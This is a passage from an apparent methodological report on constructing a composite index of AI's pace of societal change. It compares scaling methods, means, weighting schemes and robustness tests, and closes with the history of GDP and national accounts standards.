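In Year A, AI systems improve twice as fast as usual while the mix of jobs changes more slowly than usual. In Year B, the systems improve only a little faster than usual, but adoption and changes in work speed up, as might happen when firms catch up with earlier inventions.

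### Four ways to reach a common scale

In these formulas, x is a component's pace in the year in question.

| Method | Formula | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum to maximum | (x − minimum)/(maximum − minimum) | A record year changes the scores of earlier years |
| Standard score | (x − average)/standard deviation | Small changes in a steady component look large |
| Fixed anchors | (x − low anchor)/(high anchor − low anchor) | Values pass the high anchor |
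| Ratio to baseline pace | x/baseline pace | The baseline is near zero |

Rescaling between the minimum and maximum gives the slowest year 0 and the fastest year 1 on each component. With only two years, Year A scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, and Year B scores 0, 0, 1 and 1. Both average 0.5, and the sizes of the differences are lost. More years help, but then each new record changes the scores of earlier years, even though their data are the same. If capability grew by 8, 10 and 15 points over three years, the second year scores 0.29 and the third 1. Growth of 22 points in a fourth year would cut those scores to 0.14 and 0.5.

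*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to rank countries within a single year, where it is less of a problem. The country that leads on an indicator still gets the top score whether it is changing quickly or slowly.

A standard score measures how far a year's value is from the average, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the values usually vary). Dubey and Chakraborty use standard scores in an index that combines countries' AI patents, venture capital and readiness for AI. They report that rescaling between the minimum and maximum gives similar results. This suggests that the ranking of countries is reliable under either method, but a measure of pace also depends on the size of the gaps, which can all change while the ranking stays the same.

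Standard scores also exaggerate changes in a component that is usually steady. Suppose the mix of jobs changes by 3 points in an average year, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and capability grows by 8 points, with a standard deviation of 4. A year in which the mix of jobs changes by 3.3 points and capability grows by 20 scores 3 on both work and capability, even though work changed only 10% faster than average and capability grew 150% faster.

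Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, considers both methods unsuitable for comparisons over time, because minimums, maximums, averages and standard deviations can all change as new data come in. Fixing the reference points in advance avoids this problem. In *Quantifying the AI Gap*, Li and Yin (2025) set a low and a high anchor for each indicator, based on things like international benchmarks and policy goals. The United States scores 68.1 on their index and China 59.4.

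The Human Development Index, published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), works the same way. Its anchors for life expectancy are 20 and 85 years, so Benin, at 60.8 years, scores (60.8 − 20)/(85 − 20) = 0.628. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), nine countries had passed the high anchor for income, $75,000 a person, by 2023, and income above it does not raise their scores.

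Fixed anchors also get revised sometimes. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* (1994) introduced fixed values with a minimum life expectancy of 25 years, not 20. UNDP (2014) announced fixed maximums again and hoped to keep them for at least five years. An AI index might need to revise its anchors sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the pace of capability improvement nearly doubled in 2024, so an anchor that looked generous in 2023 could have been out of date a year later.

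Anchors also affect how much each component counts, even when the components have equal weights on paper. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4 times baseline pace for capability and from 0 to 2 times for the other components. Year A then averages 0.56 and Year B 0.63. If capability instead runs from 0 to 2 and work from 0 to 4, Year A averages 0.64 and Year B 0.61, which makes Year A the faster year.

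The ratio to baseline pace is the easiest of the four to understand. It has no ceiling, and new data don't alter old values. But it becomes unreliable when the baseline pace is close to zero. Suppose the share of firms using AI agents grew by 0.1 percentage points a year in the reference period and by 5 points this year. The ratio is 50, and if the other three components are at 1, the average is 13.25. If the survey was off by 0.1 points and the true baseline was 0.2, the ratio is 25 and the average falls by nearly half, to 7.

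A longer or later reference period can fix this, provided the makers choose it before they know how it affects the result. Otherwise they should leave the component out until it has a usable baseline. With that exception, the ratio is the best choice for a measure of pace.

### Why percentages need care

Before calculating a ratio for adoption, the makers have to decide what counts as equal growth. A rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% are both 10 percentage points, but the first doubles the number of users and the second increases it by a fifth. A compromise between counting percentage points and counting relative growth is to use log-odds, which also appear in the equation for the ECI. For a share p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). The rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.81 and the rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, so by this measure the first rise is twice as large.

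The argument for log-odds is that new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. If the curve is logistic, the log-odds of adoption rise by the same amount every year. In percentage points, every successful technology would appear to speed up and then slow down, even if its spread was ordinary.

When adoption in the invented country went from 20% to 30% and then to 45%, its log-odds rose by 0.54 and then by 0.65, an acceleration of 20%.

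Log-odds also have faults. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.69 to the log-odds, almost as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, though few people would notice it and it could easily be sampling error in a survey. The formula also assumes that everybody will eventually adopt the technology. If only 80% ever will, the rise from 50% to 60% should count as ln(60/20) − ln(50/30), or 0.59 instead of 0.41. Log-odds are therefore most useful between about 10% and 90%, for things that nearly everyone could come to use.

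### Adding or multiplying

The obvious way to combine the components is the plain average, or arithmetic mean. With equal weights, Year A comes to 5.5/4 = 1.375 and Year B to 5.6/4 = 1.40, which is close to a tie. The geometric mean multiplies the components and takes the fourth root:

- Year A: (2.0 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.8)^(1/4) = 2.88^(1/4) = 1.30
- Year B: (1.2 × 1.3 × 1.6 × 1.5)^(1/4) = 3.744^(1/4) = 1.39

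Year B's lead grows from 2% to 7% because its components are more even. In a geometric mean, a doubling cancels a halving, so 2 and 0.5 average 1, whereas their arithmetic mean is 1.25. The two means are equal when all the components are equal, and the geometric mean falls further below the arithmetic mean the more the components differ. *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) lists this penalty for uneven components among the reasons to prefer the geometric mean.

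The OECD illustrates how the geometric mean penalises uneven scores with two hypothetical countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. One extra point on a low score raises the uneven country's geometric mean by 19%, compared with 4% for an extra point in the even country. When the OECD recalculated a technology index for 23 countries, South Korea came fifth by the arithmetic mean and sixteenth by the geometric mean, with equal weights both times.

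Penalising imbalance makes sense for human development, because a high income doesn't make up for a short life, but the case is weaker for the pace of AI. A year with component scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 and a year with scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 both average 2, but their geometric means are 1.86 and 1.50. The second year scores lower, although it would worry Cotra more. It is fair for the composite to reflect that AI has changed society less in such a year, but this makes a geometric mean an unreliable warning of a sudden jump in capability.

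A geometric mean is also zero whenever any component is zero. If work did not change at all in some year, the whole composite would be zero, however fast everything else was changing. UNDP has a similar problem when it measures inequality in schooling, so it adds one year to everybody's figure. The makers of a composite could instead set a minimum value for each component, but a component at a low minimum would still pull the composite down sharply. With work at 0.1 instead of 0.8, Year A's geometric mean would be 0.77, against an arithmetic mean of 1.2.

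### Which averages survive a change of units

*Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) gives a stronger argument for the geometric mean by working out which averages rank situations in the same order whatever units are used. Welsch illustrates the problem with Dutch pollution. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, and phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotonnes. The arithmetic mean fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have declined. If phosphorus is measured in units a tenth of the size, it rose from 3,060 to 3,100, and the arithmetic mean rose from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean fell by 1.8% with either unit.

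Their general result depends on what kind of scale each component has:

- If every component has a true zero but its own arbitrary unit, as weights and lengths do, only a geometric mean gives an order that never depends on the units.
- An arithmetic mean is safe only if a change of unit has to apply to all the components at once.
- If both the zero and the unit are arbitrary for each component, as with temperature, no average is safe, and the index can only follow a single component.

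A pace has a true zero, because zero means no change. This holds even for the pace of the ECI, although the index's zero is arbitrary, since the number of points it gains in a year doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

Dividing by a baseline might seem to make all this irrelevant, because the original units cancel out. But the baseline then becomes the unit, and the choice of reference period is arbitrary too. Suppose the makers pick an earlier period for capability, in which it grew half as fast. Capability now reads 4.0 in Year A and 2.4 in Year B:

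| | Year A | Year B | Faster year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, original baseline | 1.375 | 1.40 | B |
| Arithmetic mean, capability baseline halved | 1.875 | 1.70 | A |
| Geometric mean, original baseline | 1.30 | 1.39 | B, by 7% |
| Geometric mean, capability baseline halved | 1.55 | 1.65 | B, by 7% |

Lowering the capability baseline by just over 11% would reverse the order of the arithmetic means. Real baselines are uncertain by much more than that, as Epoch AI's range of 6 to 11 points a year for capability shows. The geometric means also rise when the baseline is lowered, so they aren't a reliable measure of how much faster either year was than "normal". But Year B's geometric mean is 7% higher than Year A's whatever the baseline. For a measure meant mainly to compare years, that is a good reason to use the geometric mean despite its trouble with zeros.

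The geometric mean protects against changes of unit but not against changes in the kind of scale. For instance, capability measured by METR's time horizon can be 28 or 1.9, depending on whether one counts minutes or doublings. With the other three components at 1, switching from minutes to doublings changes the arithmetic mean from 7.75 to 1.23, and the geometric mean only from 2.30 to 1.17.

Counting how many components were faster in one year than in the other avoids units altogether. The OECD discusses such methods for cases where a high score on one component should not make up for a low one on another. Here, Year A was faster on capability and applications and Year B on adoption and work, so the result is a tie. Such counts can also produce cycles, which would make a series useless for tracking pace. Welsch gives an example with three pollutants, at 2, 6 and 3 in the first period, 4,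 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. By majority, pollution got worse from the first period to the second and again from the second to the third, yet the third was better than the first.

### Joining old and new series

Some components will stop being useful, as a benchmark does once models score near its maximum. The replacement has no data for the reference period, so it has no baseline. Chain-linking supplies one from a year in which both measures are available, so that the switch doesn't cause a jump in the series. Suppose that in such a year capability grows at 1.6 times its baseline pace on the old measure and by 20 points on the new one. If both reflect the same pace, the new measure's baseline must be 20/1.6 = 12.5 points a year. If the new measure grows by 25 points the next year, the component is 25/12.5 = 2.0.

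Every later value then depends on that one overlapping year. If the old measure was close to saturation and read 1.6 when the true pace was 2.0, every later value will be 20% too low. Errors multiply from link to link, so three links that are each 10% too low leave the component 27% too low. If the components are combined with a geometric mean, a bad link lowers the composite by the same proportion in every later year, so comparisons among those years are still correct, but comparisons across the link are not.

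The makers should therefore introduce a replacement while the old measure still works, and run the two side by side for several years. That takes planning, because people tend to look for a new benchmark only when the old one has failed. The Census Bureau had no such overlap when it changed its question about AI.

### Missing and late figures

Data for the components also become available at different times. Test scores appear within days of a model's release, but a count of applications that have reached a minimum number of users can take a year longer, and people will want a figure for the composite before then.

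Fattorini and colleagues drop an indicator that is missing for every country and divide its weight among the others. They warn that gaps in the data can make scores hard to compare between years. If a delayed labour survey left the work component missing for both illustrative years, the arithmetic mean of the remaining three would be 1.57 for Year A and 1.37 for Year B, and the geometric mean would be 1.53 and 1.36. Year A would now look clearly faster by either method. Dropping a component is harmless only if its value would have been close to the average of the others, which can't be known while it is missing.

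Another option is to carry the last known figure forward. If Year B follows Year A and Year B's work figure is late, using Year A's 0.8 gives Year B an arithmetic mean of 1.23 instead of 1.40. This method misses any change in the late component, so it is least accurate in years when that component changes a lot, which are also the years when the composite matters most.

A related series can often give a better estimate of a late figure. When a country's income figure is late, UNDP takes the last available one and applies the growth rate of GDP per person, which usually moves in step with income. Late figures for AI adoption could be estimated in a similar way from the plans that businesses report to the Census Bureau.

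The OECD repeats an old warning that filling in missing data is "both seductive and dangerous", because people forget afterwards that some of the figures were guesses. It also points out that figures are often missing for a reason. People with high incomes, for instance, are less likely to report them. An AI company might likewise stop publishing a figure when it became commercially sensitive, and an estimate based on earlier years would miss the change that made it sensitive.

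The safest approach is to calculate the composite with several plausible values for the missing figure and publish the range of results. If Year B's work figure could be anything from 0.8 to 1.5, its arithmetic mean lies between 1.23 and 1.40. Year A's 1.375 falls inside that range, so the makers should not yet say which year was faster. They can label the range provisional and give a date for the final figure.

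## Choosing the weights

The averages in the last section gave every component the same weight and showed slightly faster change in Year B than in Year A. The makers of a composite could choose other weights, and no measurement would prove those weights wrong, because a weight expresses how much somebody thinks a component matters.

Gross domestic product largely avoids this problem by using prices. If a haircut costs $30 and a loaf of bread $3, statisticians count one haircut as much as ten loaves, and those prices reflect buyers' own decisions. Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, argues in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011) that economic theory supports using prices as weights in competitive markets, although an economist would still have to allow for inequality. But Mahbub ul Haq, who created the Human Development Index (HDI), distrusted any measure that "values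 a gun several hundred times more than a bottle of milk", as Klugman and Kovacevic (2011) recall in *Measuring Wellbeing*.

Ravallion uses the term "mashup index" for a composite whose makers can choose the components and weights almost freely, because no theory guides the choice. A composite of AI's pace would be a mashup index. Nobody buys or sells a faster change in the mix of jobs, so it has no market price that could serve as a weight. Researchers could ask people what they would pay for it, but a programmer might pay to slow the change down and her employer to speed it up. Their answers would show how much they liked the change, not how fast it was.

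### How little it takes to reverse the result

In the illustrative data, Year A has components of 2.0 for capability, 1.5 for applications, 1.2 for adoption and 0.8 for work, and Year B has 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.5 in the same order. The table shows the arithmetic mean with equal weights, then with each component in turn weighted at 40% and the others at 20% each.

| Weights | Year A | Year B | Faster year |
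|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.375 | 1.40 | B |
| Capability 40% | 1.50 | 1.36 | A |
| Applications 40% | 1.40 | 1.38 | A |
| Adoption 40% | 1.34 | 1.44 | B |
| Work 40% | 1.26 | 1.42 | B |

A weight on capability well below 40% is enough to reverse the result. Suppose capability has a weight of w and the other three share the rest equally. Those three average 1.167 in Year A and 1.467 in Year B, so Year B is 0.3 ahead on them and 0.8 behind on capability. The two years tie when 0.8w = 0.3(1 − w), which gives w = 0.3/1.1, or about 27%, compared with 25% under equal weights. Year A also becomes the faster year if the weight on work falls below 22%.

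A geometric mean uses the weights as exponents. This gives Year B a larger lead, so capability needs a weight of about 34% to overturn it. Two sensible people could choose 25% and 35% without feeling that they disagreed about anything important, but their choices would put different years ahead.

### Equal weights and the number of components

Ian Morris, a historian at Stanford, used equal weights for a much longer comparison. In *Social Development* (2010), he scored the most developed parts of the East and the West from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE on four traits: energy use per person, the size of the largest city (as a sign of how well a society could organise itself), war-making capacity and information technology. The society that did best on a trait in 2000 received 250 points for it, and all other scores were set in proportion. For example, Americans each used about 230,000 kilocalories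 of energy a day and received 250 points, while the Japanese used 104,000 and received 113.

Morris took his reason for using equal weights from the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who chose them in 1956 "because no obvious reason appeared for giving one any more weight than another". Morris adds that even if there were good reasons to favour one trait, nobody could assume that the same weights had been right for 16,000 years and in both regions. This is a fair objection to any fixed set of weights, including equal ones. If the importance of writing relative to armies kept changing, equal weights were wrong for most of that time.

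Equal weights are simple and leave less room for suspicion. An index maker who gives capability 31% has to explain why it isn't 29%. When UNDP changed most of the HDI's formula in 2010, it kept equal weights for health, education and income.

But whoever uses equal weights still has to decide what counts as one component. Suppose the makers of the AI composite use both the ECI and METR's time horizon to measure capability, and list them as separate components. The composite then has five components at 20% each, so capability counts for 40%. If both measures show the same pace, the result is 1.50 for Year A and 1.36 for Year B, the same as if the makers had openly raised capability's weight.

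They could also decide that new applications and adoption overlap so much that they should be one component. Averaging the two gives 1.35 for Year A and 1.45 for Year B. With three components weighted at a third each, both years come to 1.38, an exact tie. Equal weights can therefore put either year ahead, or neither, on the same data, depending on how the makers define the components.

### Weights from experts

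Makers of an index can instead ask experts how much each part should count. For the September 2024 version of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, Fattorini and colleagues had four senior members of the AI Index team separately score the tool's 42 indicators, and the eight pillars that group them, from 0 to 10. They then took the median score for each. Among the pillars, research and development and the economy each received 10, infrastructure 8, policy 7, responsible AI and public opinion 6 each, education 5 and diversity 3.

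An indicator's share of the overall index is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. Public opinion has 6 of the 55 points given to pillars, or 10.9%. The tone of social media posts about AI has 9 of the 23 points within that pillar, or 39.1%, so it makes up 4.3% of the index. The same calculation for some other indicators gives odd results:

| Indicator | Pillar | Experts' score | Share of the index |
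|---|---|---|---|
| Gender balance of AI talent | Diversity | 10 | 5.5% |
| Tone of social media posts about AI | Public opinion | 9 | 4.3% |
| Internet speed | Infrastructure | 8 | 3.1% |
| Private investment in AI | Economy | 10 | 2.2% |
| Notable AI models | Research and development | 9 | 1.7% |

The tone of social media posts counts for two and a half times as much as a country's output of notable AI models, although the experts gave both a 9. They ranked diversity last among the pillars, yet its only indicator counts for more than three times as much as notable models, because research and development divides its share among 13 indicators. Research as a whole still has 18% of the index and diversity only 5%, but it is hard to believe that the experts wanted internet speed to count for more than private investment in AI.

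Later editions can also shift these shares by accident. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* has fewer indicators. Whenever the team drops an indicator, the others in its pillar gain weight unless somebody resets the scores. The team can fix this by showing experts the final shares, letting them object, and doing so again whenever the list of indicators changes.

Li and Yin set the weights in their index of AI in the United States and China by combining expert judgement with data. They give 20% each to research and to industry, 15% each to technical performance and to education and talent, and 10% each to policy, social impact and AI for science. Their reasons mostly describe what each dimension measures. Research, for example, gets 20% as "the fundamental engine for innovation", which supports including it but doesn't explain why its weight is 20% rather than 15%.

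The United States leads overall, but China leads on social impact, by which Li and Yin mean how far AI has spread into daily life. China scores 7.0 out of 10 on that dimension, and the United States scores 4.1. On the other six dimensions together, the United States has 71% of the available points and China has 58%. If the weight on social impact rose and the other weights shrank in proportion, China would overtake the United States at a weight of about 31%. At 50%, China would lead by 64 to 56.

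Li and Yin wanted to compare national AI capacity, so a 10% weight for social impact may suit their purpose. Someone who wanted to know where AI had changed daily life the most might reasonably give it half. Because the weights depend on the purpose, experts can't settle them by knowing more about AI. They can say whether a survey is reliable or two indicators overlap, but an engineer who knows how a model works has no special knowledge of how much its progress should count relative to a change in people's jobs.

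### Weights from the data

Statisticians can calculate weights from the data without asking anyone, usually with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the components that varies most from case to case, and it gives large weights to components that rise and fall together. If tall people in a group also tend to have long arms and large feet, for example, the result is a measure of overall size that combines height, arm length and foot size.

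Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018) applied principal component analysis to Seshat, a databank of past societies. They scored 414 societies from the past 10,000 years on nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of government, writing and money. One principal component captured about three quarters of the variation. Large societies also tended to have officials, texts and coins, so a single scale of complexity describes the sample fairly well.

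This was a good use of the method because Turchin and colleagues wanted to know whether those characteristics go together. If they do rise together, almost any sensible weights will put societies in nearly the same order. Morris found something similar when he used energy use alone. The West was still ahead for about 90% of the period, and the East was ahead from roughly 550 to 1750. In Dubey and Chakraborty's index of countries, the rankings produced by equal weights and by principal-component weights had a correlation above 0.99.

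For a measure of AI's pace, principal component analysis has two serious faults. The first is that it sets weights by how the components vary together, so a component that moves independently of the others gets little or no weight, however important it is. Suppose applications and adoption have a correlation of 0.9, changes in work are unrelated to either, and all three are scaled to have the same spread. The first principal component then weights applications and adoption equally and gives work a weight of zero.

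Delays cause more trouble, because they can make faster change in one component lower the measure of AI's pace. In the earlier example, a burst of progress reaches the labour market three years late, so capability is high whenever change in work is low, and vice versa. The weighted sum that varies most is then capability minus work or, since the signs are arbitrary, work minus capability.

People who use principal components to weight an index assume that everything in the index reflects one underlying thing. This is a reasonable starting point for the ECI, where every benchmark is supposed to test the same general capability. But the components of AI's pace can move separately, and the gaps between them matter most to people who want to know whether society is keeping up with the technology.

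### A weight is not a component's influence

A component with a quarter of the weight may not account for a quarter of the changes in the composite. Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli made this point about published rankings in *Ratings and rankings* (2013). They proposed measuring a component's influence by how much less the composite would vary, on average, if that component stayed fixed.

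A composite might have two uncorrelated components, each with a weight of 0.5. From year to year, one has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the other 0.1. Their weighted contributions have standard deviations of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Squaring these gives variances of 0.04 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.0425. The more variable component accounts for 94% of the variance, and the other has almost no effect on whether the composite rises or falls.

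Morris's index, for example, weighted its four components equally, but it mostly followed energy in one period and war-making capacity and information technology in another. Western energy use in 1900 was about 92,000 kilocalories a day per person, which scores 100 points. The largest city was about a quarter the size of the largest in 2000, war-making capacity was a fiftieth of its 2000 level and information technology an eightieth, which gives about 63, 5 and 3 points. Energy therefore supplied nearly 60% of the West's score in 1900, despite a nominal weight of 25%. Over the next hundred years, war-making and information technology each added about 245 points, while energy added only 150.

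Correlation also changes a component's influence. Suppose four components have equal weights and equal spreads. Two of them, say applications and adoption, always move together, and the others are independent. The pair acts like one component with a weight of 0.5, but it accounts for 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²), or 67%, of the composite's variance.

Adjusting the weights until every component has the same influence would often be a mistake for a measure of pace. In the example with spreads of 0.4 and 0.1, equal influence would require weights of 0.2 and 0.8. But if capability jumps from year to year while the mix of jobs changes steadily, a composite ought to reflect mainly the jumps, because that is where most of the change occurred. Quadrupling the relative weight of a steady component would mostly magnify small errors in the labour survey. It is better to leave the weights alone and publish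 each component's influence beside its weight, so that readers who see "work: 25%" don't assume that a quarter of the movement comes from work.

### Trade-offs that readers don't see

Any set of weights also implies how large a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Ravallion calculated how much extra income would keep a country's HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was $0.51 per person a year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's HDI would therefore have risen if a policy had raised average annual income by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year.

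This followed from UNDP's switch to a geometric mean in 2010. With income per person y and life expectancy L, the formula makes one year of life worth

y × ln(y/163)/(L − 20)

where $163 and 20 years are the bottom of the income and life expectancy scales. Zimbabwe had an income of about $176 and a life expectancy of 47, which gives 176 × 0.077/27, or $0.50, close to Ravallion's figure. A country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80 comes to about $4,800. An arithmetic mean on the same scales would have put the Zimbabwean figure at about $18. Education had its own exchange rate. Ravallion found in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new formula valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

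Francisco Rodriguez, who led UNDP's research team, replied in *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa* (2010). He wrote that the HDI measures people's "capabilities", meaning their opportunities to live the kind of life they choose, rather than their welfare, so its exchange rates are not values of life. Extra income adds a great deal to those opportunities in a poor country and almost nothing in a rich one, which is why it takes so many dollars to offset a year of life there. He also defended the geometric mean, arguing that a country should put more emphasis on health after an HIV epidemic than before. Under the old formula, the importance of health did not depend on how bad health was.

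In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion answered that a trade-off is the ratio of two components' marginal weights, so anyone who cares how far one component can make up for another already cares about trade-offs. He had also proposed a different formula that would avoid treating income as a perfect substitute for health, without producing such extreme results.

Rodriguez is right that the $0.51 figure doesn't measure what a Zimbabwean life is worth, but his defence doesn't explain why it is so low. The main reason is that Zimbabwe's income was just above the $163 minimum, where the logarithm in the formula is nearly zero. With a minimum of $100, the same year of life would have been worth about $3.70. No theory of human opportunity justifies starting the scale at $163, and few readers of the HDI could have known how much depended on that choice.

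*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the type of index Ravallion preferred has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. Makers of a composite should therefore check both its trade-offs and its rankings before settling on a formula.

The trade-offs in a composite of AI's pace are easy to calculate. Suppose a country has 100 million workers, and the baseline pace is 8 ECI points a year for capability and 3% of workers changing occupation a year for work. With an arithmetic mean and equal weights, 8 more ECI points in a year count as much as 3 million more workers changing occupation. If capability has a weight of 0.4 and work 0.2, those 8 points count as much as 6 million more workers changing occupation.

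A geometric mean doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, but with equal weights its rate of exchange between capability and work changes from year to year. For small changes in either component, the rate per 8 ECI points is 3 million workers multiplied by the work component and divided by the capability component. That is 3 × 0.8/2.0, or 1.2 million workers, in Year A and 3 × 1.5/1.2, or 3.75 million, in Year B.

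Most people have no opinion about whether capability should have a weight of 0.25 or 0.4. They are more likely to have one about whether 8 points on a test scale matter as much as 3 million people changing occupation, if someone explains what a model that scores 8 points higher can do. When the makers of an index publish their trade-offs in these terms, critics can dispute specific ones.

### Trying many sets of weights

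Since nobody can prove one set of weights right, the makers should find out how many sets would support their conclusion. They can do this by drawing weights at random. Three random points on a line from 0 to 1 cut it into four pieces, whose lengths serve as the weights. The makers then calculate the measure for both years with those weights, note which year had faster change, and repeat the process 10,000 times with new random points.

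For the illustrative data, Year B is faster in about 55% of draws with an arithmetic mean and 63% with a geometric mean. Neither result is enough to establish which year was faster. Other comparisons depend much less on the weights. The invented year from the start of the report, with components of 3, 2, 2 and 1, is faster than Year B in about 95% of draws with an arithmetic mean. It is slower only when work has a very large weight, more than about 66% if the other components share the rest equally.

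The same invented year beats Year A in every draw because it is faster on all four components. A result like this doesn't depend on the baselines, the choice between the two kinds of mean, or the weights, provided no weight is negative. That makes it the strongest comparison a composite can offer, though anyone could see it from the four numbers alone.

A figure of 55% means that Year B came out faster under 55% of the sets of weights drawn, not that there is a 55% chance it was faster. The share depends on how the sets are drawn. This method includes some that hardly anyone would defend, such as those giving 90% of the weight to new applications. Drawing only sets close to equal weights would give a different share.

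Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, suggest a stricter test that avoids this arbitrariness. People first agree on the smallest and largest weight each component could reasonably have. A comparison is robust if it holds for every set of weights within those limits. When the composite is an arithmetic mean, it is enough to check the corners of the permitted range, because the extreme results always occur there.

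If every component must have at least 20%, the corners are the four unequal sets in the table above, where one component has 40%. Year A scores higher at two of them and Year B at the other two, so even people who agreed on such narrow limits couldn't say which year was faster. The invented year scores higher than Year B at all four corners, even when the limits are as wide as 10% and 50%. This test is appealing because people with different views only have to agree on which weights are unreasonable, not on exact weights. They may find even that difficult if they know which answer each limit favours.

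The 2026 edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which ranks 135 countries on how well they govern AI, reports one such test, an independent statistical "pre-audit" that used an adapted version of the European Commission's auditing tool. Daniela Benavente, a co-author of the index, also helped write the guide to that tool. The pre-audit recalculated the ranking under 47 models, which combined different ways of scaling, weighting and averaging the data. The weights were the index's own, equal weights, or random weights drawn from a set range.

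The index gives 60% of the weight to AI policy, 30% to enabling conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% to the involvement of civil society. Equal weights changed the ranking more than random weights did, but mainly because the random weights were closer to the index's own. Using geometric means changed the ranking most, because many countries score zero on at least one part of the index.

Norway ranked first throughout the range the index reports, but ranks in the middle of the table varied much more. South Africa ranks 77th but could be anywhere from 48th to 79th, while China ranks 42nd but could be as low as 72nd. Even under the simpler models, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

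The pre-audit also found that two equally weighted indicators within one dimension of the index differed in influence. The fairness indicator had a correlation of 0.93 with the dimension's score, while the environmental impact indicator had a correlation of 0.70. The team considered giving fairness less weight and environmental impact more, but kept the weights equal because that was simpler to explain.

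Adeleke and colleagues hope to raise the weight on civil society once they have better data, so the current low weight partly reflects how far they trust the figures, not just how much they think civil society matters. The same reasoning would reduce the weight on work in a composite of AI's pace, because the evidence there is the weakest. That would protect the composite from bad data, but it would also give the lowest weight to the change people care about most. Anyone who lowers a component's weight for this reason should publish both the weight they think it deserves and the weight they are using for now.

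The index's published ranges come from only 15 of the 47 models, all of which use arithmetic means, and they leave out each country's best and worst results from those 15. Adeleke and colleagues explain that these models are the closest to their chosen method and the easiest to interpret. But this selection excludes the geometric means, which had changed the ranking most, so the published ranges make the ranking look more stable than the full set of tests did. The makers of a composite for AI could avoid this by publishing their list of tests before running them and then reporting every result.

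## How earlier measures became accepted standards

A composite measure of how fast AI is changing society would become a standard only if enough people agreed to use it. People have agreed to use earlier measures that also required debatable choices. Some of those agreements have lasted for decades, and others have collapsed.

### GDP: Kuznets loses the argument

In 1932 the American senator Robert La Follette wanted more federal spending to end the Depression and needed better figures to decide where the money should go. His resolution directed the Commerce Department to estimate national income, according to BEA's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). The economist Simon Kuznets managed the work, and the Senate received figures for 1929 to 1932 in January 1934.

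Kuznets worried about how people would use national income estimates. In a 1934 passage quoted by PRIME, a network of economists, he complained that people took a 30% fall in national income to mean a 30% fall in welfare. He also disagreed with others about what national income should include. In 1937 he wrote that it would be valuable to have estimates that left out arms spending and other items that did people "dis-service rather than service".

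Suppose a country produces $90 billion of civilian goods and $10 billion of arms in one year, and $70 billion and $40 billion the next. Output rises by 10%, from $100 billion to $110 billion, if arms are included, but falls by 22%, from $90 billion to $70 billion, if they are not.

Kuznets lost the argument because a government preparing for war urgently needed the other version of the measure, not because anyone had refuted him. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted in Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, explains that the president would soon want a figure for the country's total capacity to produce, and would not want extra arms spending to appear as a fall in output.

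Countries then needed a common set of rules, which the United Nations first published in 1953 as the System of National Accounts. Statisticians have revised it several times since, most recently in 1993, 2008 and 2025. Finance Middle East's *New global economic measurement standards expand to cover AI* reports that the UN Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 version unanimously, after a revision led by the UN, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the OECD and the European Commission. The UN Economic and Social Council, the commission's parent body, approved it without a vote, according to the UN's record of the council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). According to SIAP's *Introduction to the 2025 System of National Accounts (2025 SNA)* (2026), the new version keeps the basic framework of 2008. That probably made it easier to agree on.

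The 2025 version includes a standard definition of AI and recommends that countries develop separate indicators for it, according to Dinero's *IMF introduces new economic standards to better measure digital assets*. The makers of a composite could adopt that definition and avoid arguing over how to define AI. The new rules also treat data as an asset. If a company spends $2 million collecting and organising data for its own use, statisticians will now count this as investment instead of a running cost, so GDP will be higher even though the company has done nothing differently. Such data is hard to value. *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025) describes work that the agency began in 2019 and methods it is still changing. Training staff to use AI still counts as a running cost, so the new rules only partly correct the J-curve.

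Governments put up with rules they dislike because a lot depends on having common ones. In Europe, the national accounts have large consequences for member states' budgets (International Statistical Institute [ISI], 2025). A country's contribution to the European Union depends partly on its national income, so each member has a reason to insist that the others calculate theirs the same way.

### The Human Development Index: a number to attract attention

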